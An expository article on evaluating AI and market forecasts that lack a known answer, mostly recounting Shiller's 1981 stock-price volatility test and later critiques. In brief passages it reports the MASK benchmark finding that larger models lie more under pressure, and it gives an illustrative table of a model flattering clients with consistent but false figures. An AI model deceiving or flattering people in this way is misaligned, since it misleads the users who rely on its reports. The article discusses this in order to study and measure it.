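# Evaluating AI judgments when the true answer never arrives

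## What it means to test a judgment whose answer never arrives

An evaluation of an AI system usually compares the system's answers with an answer key. A mathematics exercise has a solution, a program passes or fails its tests, and an election forecast comes true or does not. The event or finding that settles a question is its resolution. Many questions people now ask language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and answer in prose) are unresolvable for the person running the test, because they have no resolution or none that will come during the evaluation. Examples include whether a line of research is worth ten years of work, what a new technology will have done to the world by 2100, and which side has the better argument.

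Researchers have tested judgments without a known right answer for more than forty years. An evaluator can check whether a judge's answers relate to one another, to the judge's later answers, or to other people's answers in the ways a rational or honest judge's must. Economists did this with stock prices in 1981. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied the approach to AI systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) because they expected humans to be poor judges of models with superhuman abilities.

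### Why the answer may be missing

Some judgments can be tested by waiting. If a language model gives a probability that a government will fall by next spring, anybody can check next spring whether it fell. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls waiting for the outcome the gold standard, but impractical for anyone who wants to evaluate a model quickly. The common shortcut is to grade the model on past questions, but the model may have seen the outcomes in its training text. In that case, as *Hindcast* (2026) points out, the test measures recall rather than foresight. For other questions, hardly anyone who reads the model's answer will live long enough to check it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

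Other questions resolve only in part. An AI system that advises a court on bail predicts whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the court keeps the suspect in jail, nobody learns what would have happened, as Fluri and colleagues note, so the prediction can be checked only for suspects the court releases. These suspects are a skewed sample, since courts tend to release the people they already think safe. Policy advice has the same gap, because governments seldom get evidence about the option they turned down.

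Sometimes the answer exists but takes too much effort to find. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a model that summarises a book. Gibberish is easy to spot, but to check a fluent summary the evaluator may have to read the book, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Chess is an extreme case. An engine's evaluation of a position is right or wrong in principle, but no human can work out which, and winning the game does not reveal which moves were good.

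Other judgments have no agreed fact behind them. Huyen asks how one would define a "good" essay, and there is no standard against which to check a model's grade. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) lists the insightfulness of an explanation among the topics that resist objective scoring. More time or money would not help, and it is doubtful whether "accurate" means anything for such a grade beyond agreement with a chosen panel of readers.

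A question that nobody can score can become scorable, sometimes overnight. Until November 2026, nobody could score a model's opinion on whether VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It implies that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a large matrix (the permanent has the same formula as the determinant, without the minus signs). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that Anthropic released a proof on November 23 and OpenAI released another later the same day, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. If a model gave the conjecture a probability of 0.9 in 2024, that estimate can now be scored.

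A day later, a result contradicted what many experts believed. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to some power ω, and OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that, over the decades, colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that ω = 2. An evaluator who had used their opinion in place of the missing proof would have marked down a model for correctly doubting that ω = 2.

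It is hard to predict which open questions will be answered. P versus NP is still open. Lance Fortnow (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026) thinks resolving it remains far out of reach, because the new proof offers no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. A day later, Aaronson felt that a proof was not far off. The questions that do get answered are mostly ones that a proof can settle, so a good record on them would be weak evidence about a model's taste in research directions.

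### The Brier score and what it needs

To score a forecast in the ordinary way, a researcher first needs a number from the model. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a typical arrangement: GPT-5 and three other models each answered yes or no to a question about a future event and attached a confidence between 0 and 1. Write f for the probability that the model gives to "yes", and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference, averaged over N questions:

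Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a score of 0.141 for Gemini 3 Pro on one set of questions, and 0.132 when the model had help from a breakdown into subquestions.

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports r. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss is

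q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest, at zero, when r = q. So the forecaster minimizes their expected loss by reporting exactly what they believe. A scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the forecaster's true belief is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 0.7 to sound more certain gives 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25. The distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule because exaggerating can reduce the expected loss. With the same belief of 0.6, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.40.

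Forecasters also speak of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated forecast can still be no help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21.

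Both measures require the outcome, o. A report of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so an evaluator who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which score applies. The forecaster's own probability can't replace the missing outcome either. Substituting r for q in the formula for the expected loss gives r(1 − r), which is zero for any report of 0 or 1, so forecasters would get the best score by claiming certainty, even when they were wrong.

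Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out, though, that the evaluator needs only a chance of learning the answer. If that chance is c, the expected loss is multiplied by c, and its minimum stays at r = q. For example, an evaluator could ask experts whether ten published studies would replicate, repeat one of the studies, and pay the experts according to how well they predicted its result. This works if the experts care about expected reward and cannot tell which study will be repeated.

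The chance that a judgment gets checked must also not depend on the answer. In Lehmann's example, an adviser estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and the firm pays the adviser at the end of that quarter. The firm can't pay if it goes bankrupt, so only the score for survival matters to the adviser. That score is a penalty of r², where r is the reported risk, so the adviser does best by reporting zero, whatever they believe. Forecasts of global catastrophe have the same problem.

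### Coherence, accuracy and honesty

People who call a judgment "good" may mean that it is coherent, accurate or honest, and the distinction matters more when the true answer never arrives. A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the laws of logic and probability. A judgment is accurate if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system believes.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate coherence with a football example. A model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage, because a team has to get through the group stage to win. If the model gives only a 40 percent chance of getting through, at least one of its two forecasts is wrong. The evaluator knows this before the tournament starts, but does not know which forecast is wrong.

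None of the three properties guarantees another. A model might estimate the chance that a factory will open by June and the chance that it will open by December. The December estimate can never be lower than the June estimate. If the factory then opens in May, both events happen.

| What the model has | Believes (June, December) | Reports (June, December) | Brier score of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
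| Coherence only | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.725 |
| Accuracy only | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.002 |
| Honesty only | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.565 |

In the top row, the model tells a gloomy client what the client wants to hear and makes sure its story is consistent. In the middle row, it overstates its confidence to please an optimist and gets the order of the two figures wrong, but its answer is close to the truth by chance. Testing accuracy would take many questions, not just one about a single factory. In the bottom row, the model reports its beliefs faithfully, but they are muddled and wrong.

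Every forecast in a coherent set may still be wrong, although an incoherent set must contain at least one error. Huyen makes a similar point about AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. Researchers raised GPT-4's consistency as a judge from 65 to 77.5 percent by adding examples to its instructions, but they conceded that a consistent judge may be making the same mistakes every time.

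Honesty and accuracy are easy to confuse, because a model that knows more will say fewer false things whether or not it is inclined to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and took its consistent answer as its belief, B. They also put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie, such as writing publicity for a client, and recorded its statement, S. They measured honesty by comparing S with B, and accuracy by comparing B with the known truth. A Brier score instead measures the accuracy of what the model reports. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

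The honesty comparison needs no answer key, because the model supplies both S, its answer under pressure, and B, the belief inferred from its answer in a neutral setting. That makes it attractive for unresolvable questions, although Ren and colleagues used only verifiable facts and left out anything widely disputed. B is hard to establish, since a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass as honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021) had warned that a developer could exploit this by building a system so opaque that nobody could attribute a belief to it.

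### The martingale property

Coherence also applies across time. Aaronson gave P ≠ NP a probability of 97 percent, lowered it to 95 when AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. No one can score the 96. But the changes themselves have to obey a rule, the martingale property: a rational forecaster's expected future belief equals the present belief. In symbols, with πₜ for the belief at time t and E for the expectation given everything the forecaster knows at that time,

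E[πₜ₊₁ | information at t] = πₜ

If someone expects next week's evidence to raise their probability on balance, they already have grounds for a higher probability and should adopt it today.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the example of two tosses of a fair coin. Before the tosses, the probability that both come up heads is 25 percent. A head on the first toss raises it to 50 percent and a tail lowers it to 0, which average 25. After a first head, the second toss moves the belief from 50 percent to either 100 or 0, which average 50. The belief may change a great deal, but nobody should be able to predict whether it will next rise or fall on average, whether from the current belief, its past changes or anything else the forecaster knew.

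Under the rule, a forecaster who would raise a probability on good news must also be prepared to lower it on bad news. Suppose Aaronson, at 95 percent, had thought the next news was four times as likely to be a proof of VP ≠ VNP as a disproof (an invented figure). If a proof would raise his 95 to 96, a disproof would have to lower it to 91, because 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 91 = 95. A forecaster whose probability would rise after a proof but stay the same after a disproof breaks the rule, and an evaluator could establish that without learning whether P equals NP.

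The expectation in the formula is the forecaster's own, which limits what a test on real data can show. Suppose both coins have two heads, but the forecaster reasonably assumes they are fair. The forecast will rise from 25 to 50 to 100 percent every time, even though each update is correct given that assumption. An outsider who sees a steady drift in one direction therefore cannot tell from the drift alone whether the updating or the starting assumptions were wrong. A forecaster who always stays at 25 percent shows no drift, but may simply be ignoring the evidence.

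### A forecast of payments without end

A share entitles its owner to dividends for as long as the company pays them. On the simplest theory of its price, the one that Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, set out to test, the price is the market's best forecast of the value of that whole stream:

pₜ = Eₜ(p*ₜ), where p*ₜ = γdₜ + γ²dₜ₊₁ + γ³dₜ₊₂ + …

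Here d is each year's dividend, adjusted for inflation and long-run growth, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes distant payments count for less than near ones. Shiller called p* the ex post rational price. It is what the share turns out to have been worth, given the dividends it later paid. The sum has no last term, so nobody ever observes p* exactly.

The case is useful because the answer does arrive gradually, as dividends are paid. If dividends keep to their long-run path, Shiller's γ of 0.954 for the American market implies that about 39 percent of a share's value comes from dividends more than twenty years ahead, and only 0.6 percent from those more than 108 years ahead. Shiller had prices and dividends from 1871 to 1979, so he could compare the earliest prices, as forecasts, with nearly all of the answer, while the answer for the latest prices had hardly begun to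 arrive. Few other unresolvable questions have a century of regular numerical forecasts made by people with money at stake.

A price, however, equals the forecast only if investors discount the future at a steady rate, as the simple theory assumes. It should also drift on average, because investors require a return and each dividend takes cash out of the company. Shiller adjusts each year's price change for both effects, and under the theory what remains should be unpredictable. This is the martingale property adapted to prices. The theory also limits how widely a price can swing, given how little dividends vary, and Shiller's main test was whether prices stay within that limit.

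## 1981: the first test, on stock prices

Until the mid-1970s, economists tested the rationality of share prices by trying to predict returns. If past price changes or a company's accounts helped to predict what a share would earn next month, investors were neglecting useful information. Researchers found little that helped. According to *Volatility* (LeRoy and Steigerwald, 1995), a 1970 survey by the economist Eugene Fama convinced most academic readers that the market was efficient, meaning that prices already reflected what investors knew. Outside the universities, people complained that prices moved far too much for any news to explain. Shiller, then at the University of Pennsylvania, devised a calculation to test that complaint.

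Porter and LeRoy (1981), in *The Present-Value Relation*, independently derived similar limits on share prices and published them a month before Shiller's paper appeared. LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, recalls that the sharpest fall in American share prices since the Second World War prompted their work, and that they circulated their results in 1975. Shiller had applied the idea to bonds in 1979, arguing that long-term interest rates moved too much to be forecasts of short-term ones. Cochrane (2013), who was starting graduate school when the share-price result came out, calls it "a bombshell" and "a whole new category of test".

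The old tests and the new one bear on the same claim, as some algebra shows. Suppose investors expect every share to return a fixed percentage ρ a year, and nothing they know helps them predict a higher or lower return. Today's price must then equal the sum of the dividend and the price they expect next year, divided by 1 + ρ. Next year's price depends in the same way on the dividend and price of the year after, so one can substitute that into the formula and repeat the step for each later year. Each substitution moves the resale price further into the future. As long as prices grow more slowly than ρ, its discounted value shrinks toward zero, leaving only the discounted dividends. LeRoy stresses that, given this condition on growth, an economist who accepts that returns are unpredictable must also accept that the price is a forecast of dividends. This holds even if many investors ignore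 dividends and buy only in the hope of selling for more.

### The variance bound

In a given year, p is the price, p* is the ex post rational price, and u = p* − p is the forecast error. If p is the best forecast anyone could make with the information available at the time, u must be uncorrelated with p. If high prices usually turned out to be too high, for example, investors, who can see the price, could have improved the forecast by lowering it whenever the price was high, so p would not have been the best forecast.

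Since p* = p + u, the variance of p* (its average squared distance from its mean) depends on the variances of p and u. For two uncorrelated quantities, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

var(p*) = var(p) + var(u)

A variance cannot be negative, so

var(p) ≤ var(p*)

Under the variance bound, a rational forecast varies no more than the quantity it forecasts. Shiller (2003) points out in *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance* that the two can vary equally only if the forecaster has perfect foresight.

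A coin game illustrates the bound. It pays $10 for each head in two tosses of a fair coin, so the payout is $0, $10 or $20, with a variance of 50. A sensible forecaster who sees the first toss predicts $15 after a head and $5 after a tail. These forecasts and their errors each have a variance of 25, which add up to the payout variance of 50. An excitable forecaster predicts $20 after a head and $0 after a tail. Those forecasts have a variance of 100, twice that of the payouts, and they miss in a predictable direction, since the average payout is $15 when the forecast is $20.

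An evaluator could catch the excitable forecaster with one list of forecasts and one list of payouts, without knowing which forecast went with which game. Shiller counted this as an advantage for work on old records, where the dates of prices and dividends may not match exactly. However, the bound can only catch forecasts that vary too much. Someone who ignored the first toss and predicted $10 every time would satisfy it, because their forecasts would have zero variance.

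Shiller also explained why the best available forecast of p* cannot be p* plus random noise. A price formed that way could be right on average and would vary more than p*, but a forecaster could improve it by leaving out the noise. He asked readers to imagine a local weather forecaster whose predictions swung as share prices do while the temperature hardly moved.

### An end value for a sum without an end

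To compare the two variances, Shiller needed p* for every year, and p* depends on dividends that companies had not yet paid. To make the figures comparable across a century, he first divided prices and dividends by a wholesale price index to remove inflation. He then divided both by a long-run growth path, which rose about 1.5 percent a year for the Standard and Poor's index, so that they fluctuated around a constant level. He set the discount rate at the average dividend divided by the average price, 6.989/145.5, or 4.8 percent, which gives a discount factor of γ = 1/1.048 = 0.954.

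He then had to assume something about the end. For 1979, the last year in his data, he set p* equal to the average detrended price over the whole period. Given his choice of discount rate, this amounts to supposing that dividends would stay on their long-run path forever. Each earlier value follows from the one after it:

p*ₜ = γ(p*ₜ₊₁ + dₜ)

The p* for 1978 is the sum of the assumed 1979 value and the 1978 dividend, discounted by one year. The same calculation gives the p* for 1977 from the 1978 value, and so on back to 1871.

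At each step back, the formula multiplies the assumed value by γ. After 108 steps, its weight is 0.954¹⁰⁸, or 0.0063. If the assumed value was 50 points too low, p* is only about 0.3 points too low for 1871, but about 20 points too low for 1959 and 48 for 1978. Shiller's second data set, for the Dow Jones index, begins in 1928, where the assumed value still has a weight of about 10 percent.

Companies have since paid many of the missing dividends. Shiller redrew his graph with dividends up to 2013 in his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014). He again needed an end value, and he showed two. The value of p* for 2013 was 1292 if dividends kept growing at the previous decade's rate of 5.1 percent a year, and 669 if they grew at the 2.5 percent of the previous thirty years. The choice makes little difference to p* before 1980, the period the original paper covered, and p* still looks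 like a smooth growth line over that period. His finding that p* was stable therefore did not depend on the end value he had picked for 1979.

### Prices against dividends

Shiller ran the comparison on two indexes because each had a weakness. The Standard and Poor's index covered the market broadly from 1871 to 1979, but its membership changed, so some of the later dividends came from companies that earlier investors had not held. For the Dow, he followed the thirty companies in the 1928 index through half a century of mergers and name changes. This kept the portfolio fixed, but it covered only those thirty firms.

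Prices broke the bound in both data sets. For Standard and Poor's, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 50.12 for the price and 8.968 for p*. For the Dow, it was 355.9 for the price and 26.80 for p*. The price's standard deviation should have been no larger than that of p*, but it was about six times as large for Standard and Poor's and thirteen times as large for the Dow. West (1988), in *Bubbles, Fads and Stock Price Volatility Tests*, states the same results as ratios of variances, 31 and 176.

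Shiller's figures also give a rough idea of how well a high price predicted a high p*. The correlation between p and p* in the Standard and Poor's data was 0.39. Given that correlation and the two standard deviations, when the price was 10 points above its average, p* was typically only 0.7 points above its own, compared with 10 points if the price were a rational forecast.

The Great Depression shows why p* is so smooth. Standard and Poor's dividends were 10 to 25 percent below their growth path only in 1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938. Even four years at 25 percent below would have cost shareholders about 7 points in dividends, on an index that averaged 145.5. Shiller thought the dividends that followed could not justify the crash of 1929 to 1932. A single crash might still have been a reasonable mistake, since investors in 1932 did not know how soon dividends would recover. But prices had swung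 this much many times over the century, which he thought was too often for reasonable mistakes to explain.

### A limit on yearly changes

The comparison of levels depends on the assumed end value. Shiller had a second kind of bound that does without it, because p* drops out. It limits how much the price can change from one year to the next (Δp), given how much dividends vary:

σ(Δp) ≤ σ(d)/√(2r)

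Here σ is the standard deviation and r the discount rate. The limit depends on how far news about dividends can move the price, and that depends on when investors learn it. Prices move most when news comes in gradually and each year's surprise changes the outlook for many years ahead. News of dividends decades away would hardly affect the price, and news that came only when a dividend was paid would concern that dividend alone. Shiller could not observe what investors knew or when, so he assumed the pattern of news that allowed the largest price changes.

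He applied a similar limit to the price change after adjusting it for dividends and the required return. The table shows standard deviations for all three comparisons.

| Index | Quantity | Observed | Limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and Poor's, 1871–1979 | Price | 50.12 | 8.968 | 5.6 |
| | Yearly price change | 25.24 | 4.777 | 5.3 |
| | Adjusted price change | 25.57 | 4.721 | 5.4 |
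| Modified Dow, 1928–1979 | Price | 355.9 | 26.80 | 13.3 |
| | Yearly price change | 239.5 | 32.56 | 7.4 |
| | Adjusted price change | 242.1 | 32.20 | 7.5 |

The violations run from fivefold to thirteenfold. For the yearly change in the Standard and Poor's index, Shiller put the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval at 22.71, still nearly five times the limit. But he treated the limit as exact, although he had estimated it from the same century of dividends, and he gave no interval for the comparison of price levels.

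Porter and LeRoy were more careful about statistical significance, so their results look weaker. They used quarterly data from 1955 to 1973 for a share index and for individual companies, with earnings instead of dividends. Shiller objected that a company reinvests some of its earnings, so adding them all up counts the same money twice. Porter and LeRoy applied a correction for this. They also tested the equality from which the bound comes, var(p) + var(u) = var(p*), which is possible because the variance of the forecast error, var(u), can be calculated from the yearly surprises in the price. Prices failed both tests. West gives the ratios of variances as 16 to 148, but adds that the violation was significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the four data sets.

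If prices swing too far, they should tend to swing back, which would make returns predictable. Shiller checked this by regressing the adjusted price change on the price at the start of the year. If prices were rational forecasts, the slope would be zero. He found −0.15 for Standard and Poor's and −0.24 for the Dow, both statistically significant. After the adjustments, a Standard and Poor's price 10 points above its average tended to lose 1.5 points over the next year. But the starting price explained only 9 percent of the variation in those changes, so a researcher with fifteen or twenty years of data could easily have missed the pattern. Shiller thought that comparing variances would reveal the failure more easily in short samples. LeRoy and Steigerwald comment that he gave little support for this claim, and that Porter and LeRoy, who also made it, gave none.

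### The assumptions behind the bound

A violation shows that some part of the theory is false, but not which part. Shiller tested a joint hypothesis with three assumptions. The first is that investors have rational expectations, so the price is the best forecast their information allows. The second is that they discount future dividends at a constant rate. The third is that dividends are stationary around a trend, meaning they fluctuate around a steady growth path and the size of the fluctuations does not change over time.

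The test depends on the assumption that dividends return to their long-run path. If they can drift away from it permanently, var(p*) is not a fixed number that a century of records could reveal. Flavin (1983), in *Excess Volatility in the Financial Markets*, notes that nearly all the early studies of volatility assumed stationarity. In the abstract of a 1980 draft, Shiller wrote that the data contradict the theory "if the long-run trend of real dividends is assumed given". Critics later disputed both this assumption and the constant discount rate.

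If investors' discount rate, the return they require, rises from 4 percent in one decade to 8 percent in the next, they will pay much less for the same dividends. But if economists let the rate vary without restriction, they can't test the theory, because some series of rates will fit any prices. Shiller therefore calculated how much the rate would have to vary to explain the price changes in his data. For Standard and Poor's, its standard deviation had to be at least 4.36 percentage points. The real interest rate, net of long-run growth, would then have ranged from −3.91 to 13.52 percent, taking two standard deviations on either side of the average. For the Dow, the range would have been −8.16 to 17.27 percent. These are minimum figures, since they assume that rates rose exactly when dividends fell. Shiller judged such swings implausible, and much larger than those of ordinary interest rates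 over the same years.

Another calculation in Shiller's paper shows how heavily the thirteenfold violation depends on a fixed discount rate. To check an approximation, he recomputed p* for the Dow with a rate that followed the actual interest on commercial paper (short-term company debt), which ranged from 0.53 to 9.87 percent. The standard deviation of p* rose from 26.80 to 250.5, which closed most of the gap with the 355.9 of actual prices. Shiller had chosen a rate that fluctuated more than he expected any real rate to, so the calculation does not reconcile the theory with actual prices. Market interest rates also fit the timing of price movements badly. When Shiller used them in 2003 to discount Standard and Poor's dividends, p* was extremely high through the 1930s, when actual share prices were low.

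Investors may also have feared disasters that never came. During the Depression, they might have worried that the government would nationalize companies without compensation, a danger that would not show up in dividends if it never happened. Shiller doubted this explanation because investors would have had to fear falls in dividends many times larger than those of the Depression, and no such fall happened in a hundred years. He conceded that this did not prove them wrong to worry, but called the explanation "academic" because it relies on fears that nobody can observe or test statistically.

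A century without disaster is weak evidence that the danger was negligible, because a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a better than one-in-three chance of not happening in a hundred years. But a constant fear of disaster would only keep prices low. To make prices swing, the fear must have grown and faded many times. In his Nobel lecture, Shiller asked why such stories of disaster kept coming and going if each was reasonable when people believed it.

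## 1983 to 2021: the dispute over what the stock-price test showed

The critics of Shiller's test accepted his finding that share prices had varied several times as much as p*, the value of the dividends that companies later paid. But they doubted that a rational market would have passed the test.

### Too little history

In 1983 Flavin showed that a perfectly rational market can fail the test if the record is short. The variance bound compares true variances, but economists can only estimate these, using distances from the sample's average instead of the true average. A sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one, so the estimate tends to be too low. The error is small for a series that fluctuates randomly, but it can be large for a slow-moving series, which may spend the whole sample on one side of its true average. p* moves slowly because each year's value depends on nearly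 all the same dividends as the previous year's. The estimate of var(p*) therefore shrinks more than the estimate of var(p), and the bound can appear violated when it is not.

Flavin calculated the size of this effect for an artificial bond market. In that market, the yield on a twenty-year bond equals the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the bond's life, and investors forecast that rate as well as anyone could. The counterpart of p* is the actual average short-term rate over the same period. Its true variance is 3.80, compared with 0.62 for the yield, so the market easily satisfies the bound. The table shows what an economist with twenty-five years of quarterly data would find.

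| What the economist knows | Average estimate for the perfect-foresight yield | Average estimate for the actual yield | Chance that the bound looks violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true average and all later interest rates | 3.80 | 0.62 | 6.6% |
| All later interest rates, but only the sample average | 1.54 | 0.43 | 16.8% |
| Only the sample average, with an assumed end value | 0.15 | 0.43 | 99.9% |

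In the bottom row, the economist uses Shiller's method for share prices, which sets the unknown end value to a sample average and calculates backward. With this method, a rational market fails the test 999 times in 1,000.

Flavin also tested real Treasury bonds, using interest rates up to 1982 so that the test needed no end value. To remove the bias, Flavin averaged the squares of the yields themselves instead of their squared distances from a sample mean. The bonds passed, with an average of 19.0 for ten-year yields, under a limit of 22.0, and 10.9 for twenty-year yields, under a limit of 17.8. The steep climb in long-term yields in the late 1960s turned out to be a good forecast, since short-term rates soared between 1979 and 1982, but an observer in 1969 might well have called it an overreaction.

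Small-sample bias explains much less of the apparent excess volatility in share prices. Shiller had found that yearly price changes exceeded their theoretical limit by a factor of five. Flavin judged that using the sample average could distort this result little with more than a century of data, though removing a growth trend might introduce a further bias. West's 1988 survey cites a simulation with 100 observations in which the true ratio of the two variances was 0.81 and the average estimate was 2.2. That is a serious bias, but the ratio in Shiller's Standard and Poor's data was 31.

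### Dividends that never settle

The interest rates in Flavin's artificial market always drifted back toward a fixed average. If dividends don't do the same, the bound itself may not hold, even with a very long record.

Shiller had assumed that dividends are stationary. To see how much depends on this, suppose companies A and B each paid a dividend of $100 last year and set each new dividend by tossing a coin. Company A pays $101 after heads and $99 after tails, starting again from $100 every year. Its dividend is stationary, with a variance of 1 in any future year. Company B adds $1 to its previous dividend after heads and subtracts $1 after tails, producing what economists call a random walk. Calculated today, the variance of B's dividend is 1 for next year, 2 for the year after and 100 for a century from now, and the dividend doesn't tend to return to any particular level.

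If both coins land heads, shareholders in A receive an extra $1 and should expect nothing extra later, so the price after the payment should stay where it was. Shareholders in B receive the same extra $1 but should expect every later dividend to be $1 higher too, which is worth $20 if investors discount the future at 5 percent a year. An economist who mistook B for a company like A would see its price rise by $20 after a $1 dividend increase and conclude that its shareholders had overreacted.

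Kleidon (1986), in *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models*, simulated markets of B's kind. Each year's percentage growth in dividends was a fresh random draw, and investors priced shares rationally from past dividends. Kleidon found that these markets could also fail Shiller's test. According to West, the chance of a failure as large as the real market's was about one in two when dividends averaged 1.5 percent of the price, and one in twenty when they averaged 4 percent. A lower ratio of dividends to price means that more of a share's value comes from dividends paid after the data end. Shiller replied that the actual ratio was about 5 percent, at which the chance falls to one in a hundred.

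Kleidon proved that a violation of the bound does not by itself show that a market is irrational, but Shiller's reply suggests that a rational market was still unlikely to produce the actual violation. LeRoy and Steigerwald think neither side could have settled the dispute this way. They agree that an economist can allow for bias by simulating many rational markets and rejecting the theory only if the real market does worse on the test than nearly all of them. But the simulation needs an assumption about how much investors know. Prices vary almost as much as the bound allows when investors are well informed, because they react to news of distant dividends, but hardly move when investors are poorly informed. The theory does not specify how much investors know, so it does not set a threshold for rejection, and LeRoy and Steigerwald conclude that a formal test of the bound is "essentially impossible".

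### Managers who follow the share price

Marsh and Merton (1986), in *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests*, assumed that managers set dividends in proportion to a weighted average of the company's past share prices. Suppose they pay 5 percent of the average price over the last twenty years. If good news lifts the price from a steady $100 to $140, that average rises by only $2 in the first year, so the dividend rises from $5 to $5.10. If the price stays at $140, the dividend takes twenty years to reach $7.

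Under this rule, the dividends summed in p* and its assumed end value are all averages of prices. An average varies less than the thing averaged, so p* must vary less than the price, which is the exact reverse of Shiller's inequality. This happens in every sample, of any length, even though the investors are rational by construction. A price history therefore violates Shiller's inequality if it varies more than p*, and Marsh and Merton's if it varies less. *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis* (Merton, 1985) adds that under such a dividend policy there is no easily identified limit on yearly price changes either, so the problem also affects Shiller's second kind of bound.

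The argument shows that smooth dividends are poor evidence of smooth prospects, because managers may have smoothed them. It does not show that real investors were rational, because Marsh and Merton assumed that prices reflected the companies' true prospects and then worked out what result the test would give. If a craze had pushed prices up and managers had raised dividends in response for a few years, the early record would look much the same.

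### Two repaired tests

Several economists accepted these objections and built tests that did not need stationary dividends. Mankiw, Romer and Shapiro (1985), in *An Unbiased Reexamination of Stock Market Volatility*, brought in a third quantity, a naive forecast p°. It can be any forecast that somebody could have made at the time. Theirs supposed that the current dividend would continue forever:

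p°ₜ = dₜ γ/(1 − γ)

With a discount rate of 5 percent, that is simply twenty times the dividend. If the price p is the best forecast available, its error, p* − p, has nothing to do with anything investors already knew, including the gap between p and p°. The squared distances then add up:

E(p* − p°)² = E(p* − p)² + E(p − p°)²

No term can be negative, so two inequalities follow:

E(p* − p°)² ≥ E(p* − p)²

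E(p* − p°)² ≥ E(p − p°)²

The first inequality requires the market price to forecast p* at least as well as the naive rule does. The second requires the price to be no further from the naive forecast than p* is. They detect different faults. In the game of two coin tosses, the excitable forecaster predicts $20 or $0 after the first toss, and the naive forecast is $10. Both have a mean squared error of 50, so the excitable forecaster passes the first test. He fails the second because his mean squared distance from the naive forecast is 100, while that of p* is 50.

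Neither inequality uses a sample average, so both avoid the bias Flavin identified. Mankiw and colleagues also replaced Shiller's end value with the market price at the end of their data, at which an investor could have sold the share. On data from 1872 to 1983, share prices violated both inequalities by a wide margin. A constant multiple of the current dividend predicted p* better than the market price did. West notes that such violations tend to vanish if one assumes investors required a return of less than 4 percent a year, and grow as the assumed return approaches the roughly 8 percent they earned.

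West's own test does without p* altogether. West (1986), in *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility*, looks at innovations, the changes in a forecast that its maker did not expect. He compares the market with an imaginary economist who values the same dividends knowing nothing but past dividends. One might expect the better-informed party to be surprised more often, having more news to react to. In fact its surprises must be smaller on average. A forecaster's total error is the sum of all the surprises still to come, each discounted by its distance in time. If the yearly surprises have a variance of σ², the total error has a variance of

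γ²σ²/(1 − γ²)

Investors know everything the economist knows, so their total error cannot be larger. The factor in front of σ² is the same for both, so the investors' σ² cannot be larger either. For example, investors who learn of a dividend increase a year early react a little less because the money is still a year further away.

The proof holds even if dividends wander without bound. West estimated the economist's σ² from past dividends and the market's from past prices. In Shiller's two data sets, the variance of the market's surprises was four to twenty times its limit, depending on the index and on how he modeled dividends. The excess was statistically significant at the 0.5 percent level in every version of the test.

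West then checked his method on 1,000 simulated rational markets. He chose the case least favorable to him, in which investors knew no more than the economist. The correct estimate was zero excess, but the median estimate was 15 percent, so the test is biased toward finding excess. Even so, fewer than one in ten simulated markets produced figures as extreme as the real ones. West also calculated how much the return investors require would have to vary to explain the result. Its standard deviation would have to be at least 12 percentage points, which implies expected real returns ranging from −17 to 31 percent a year.

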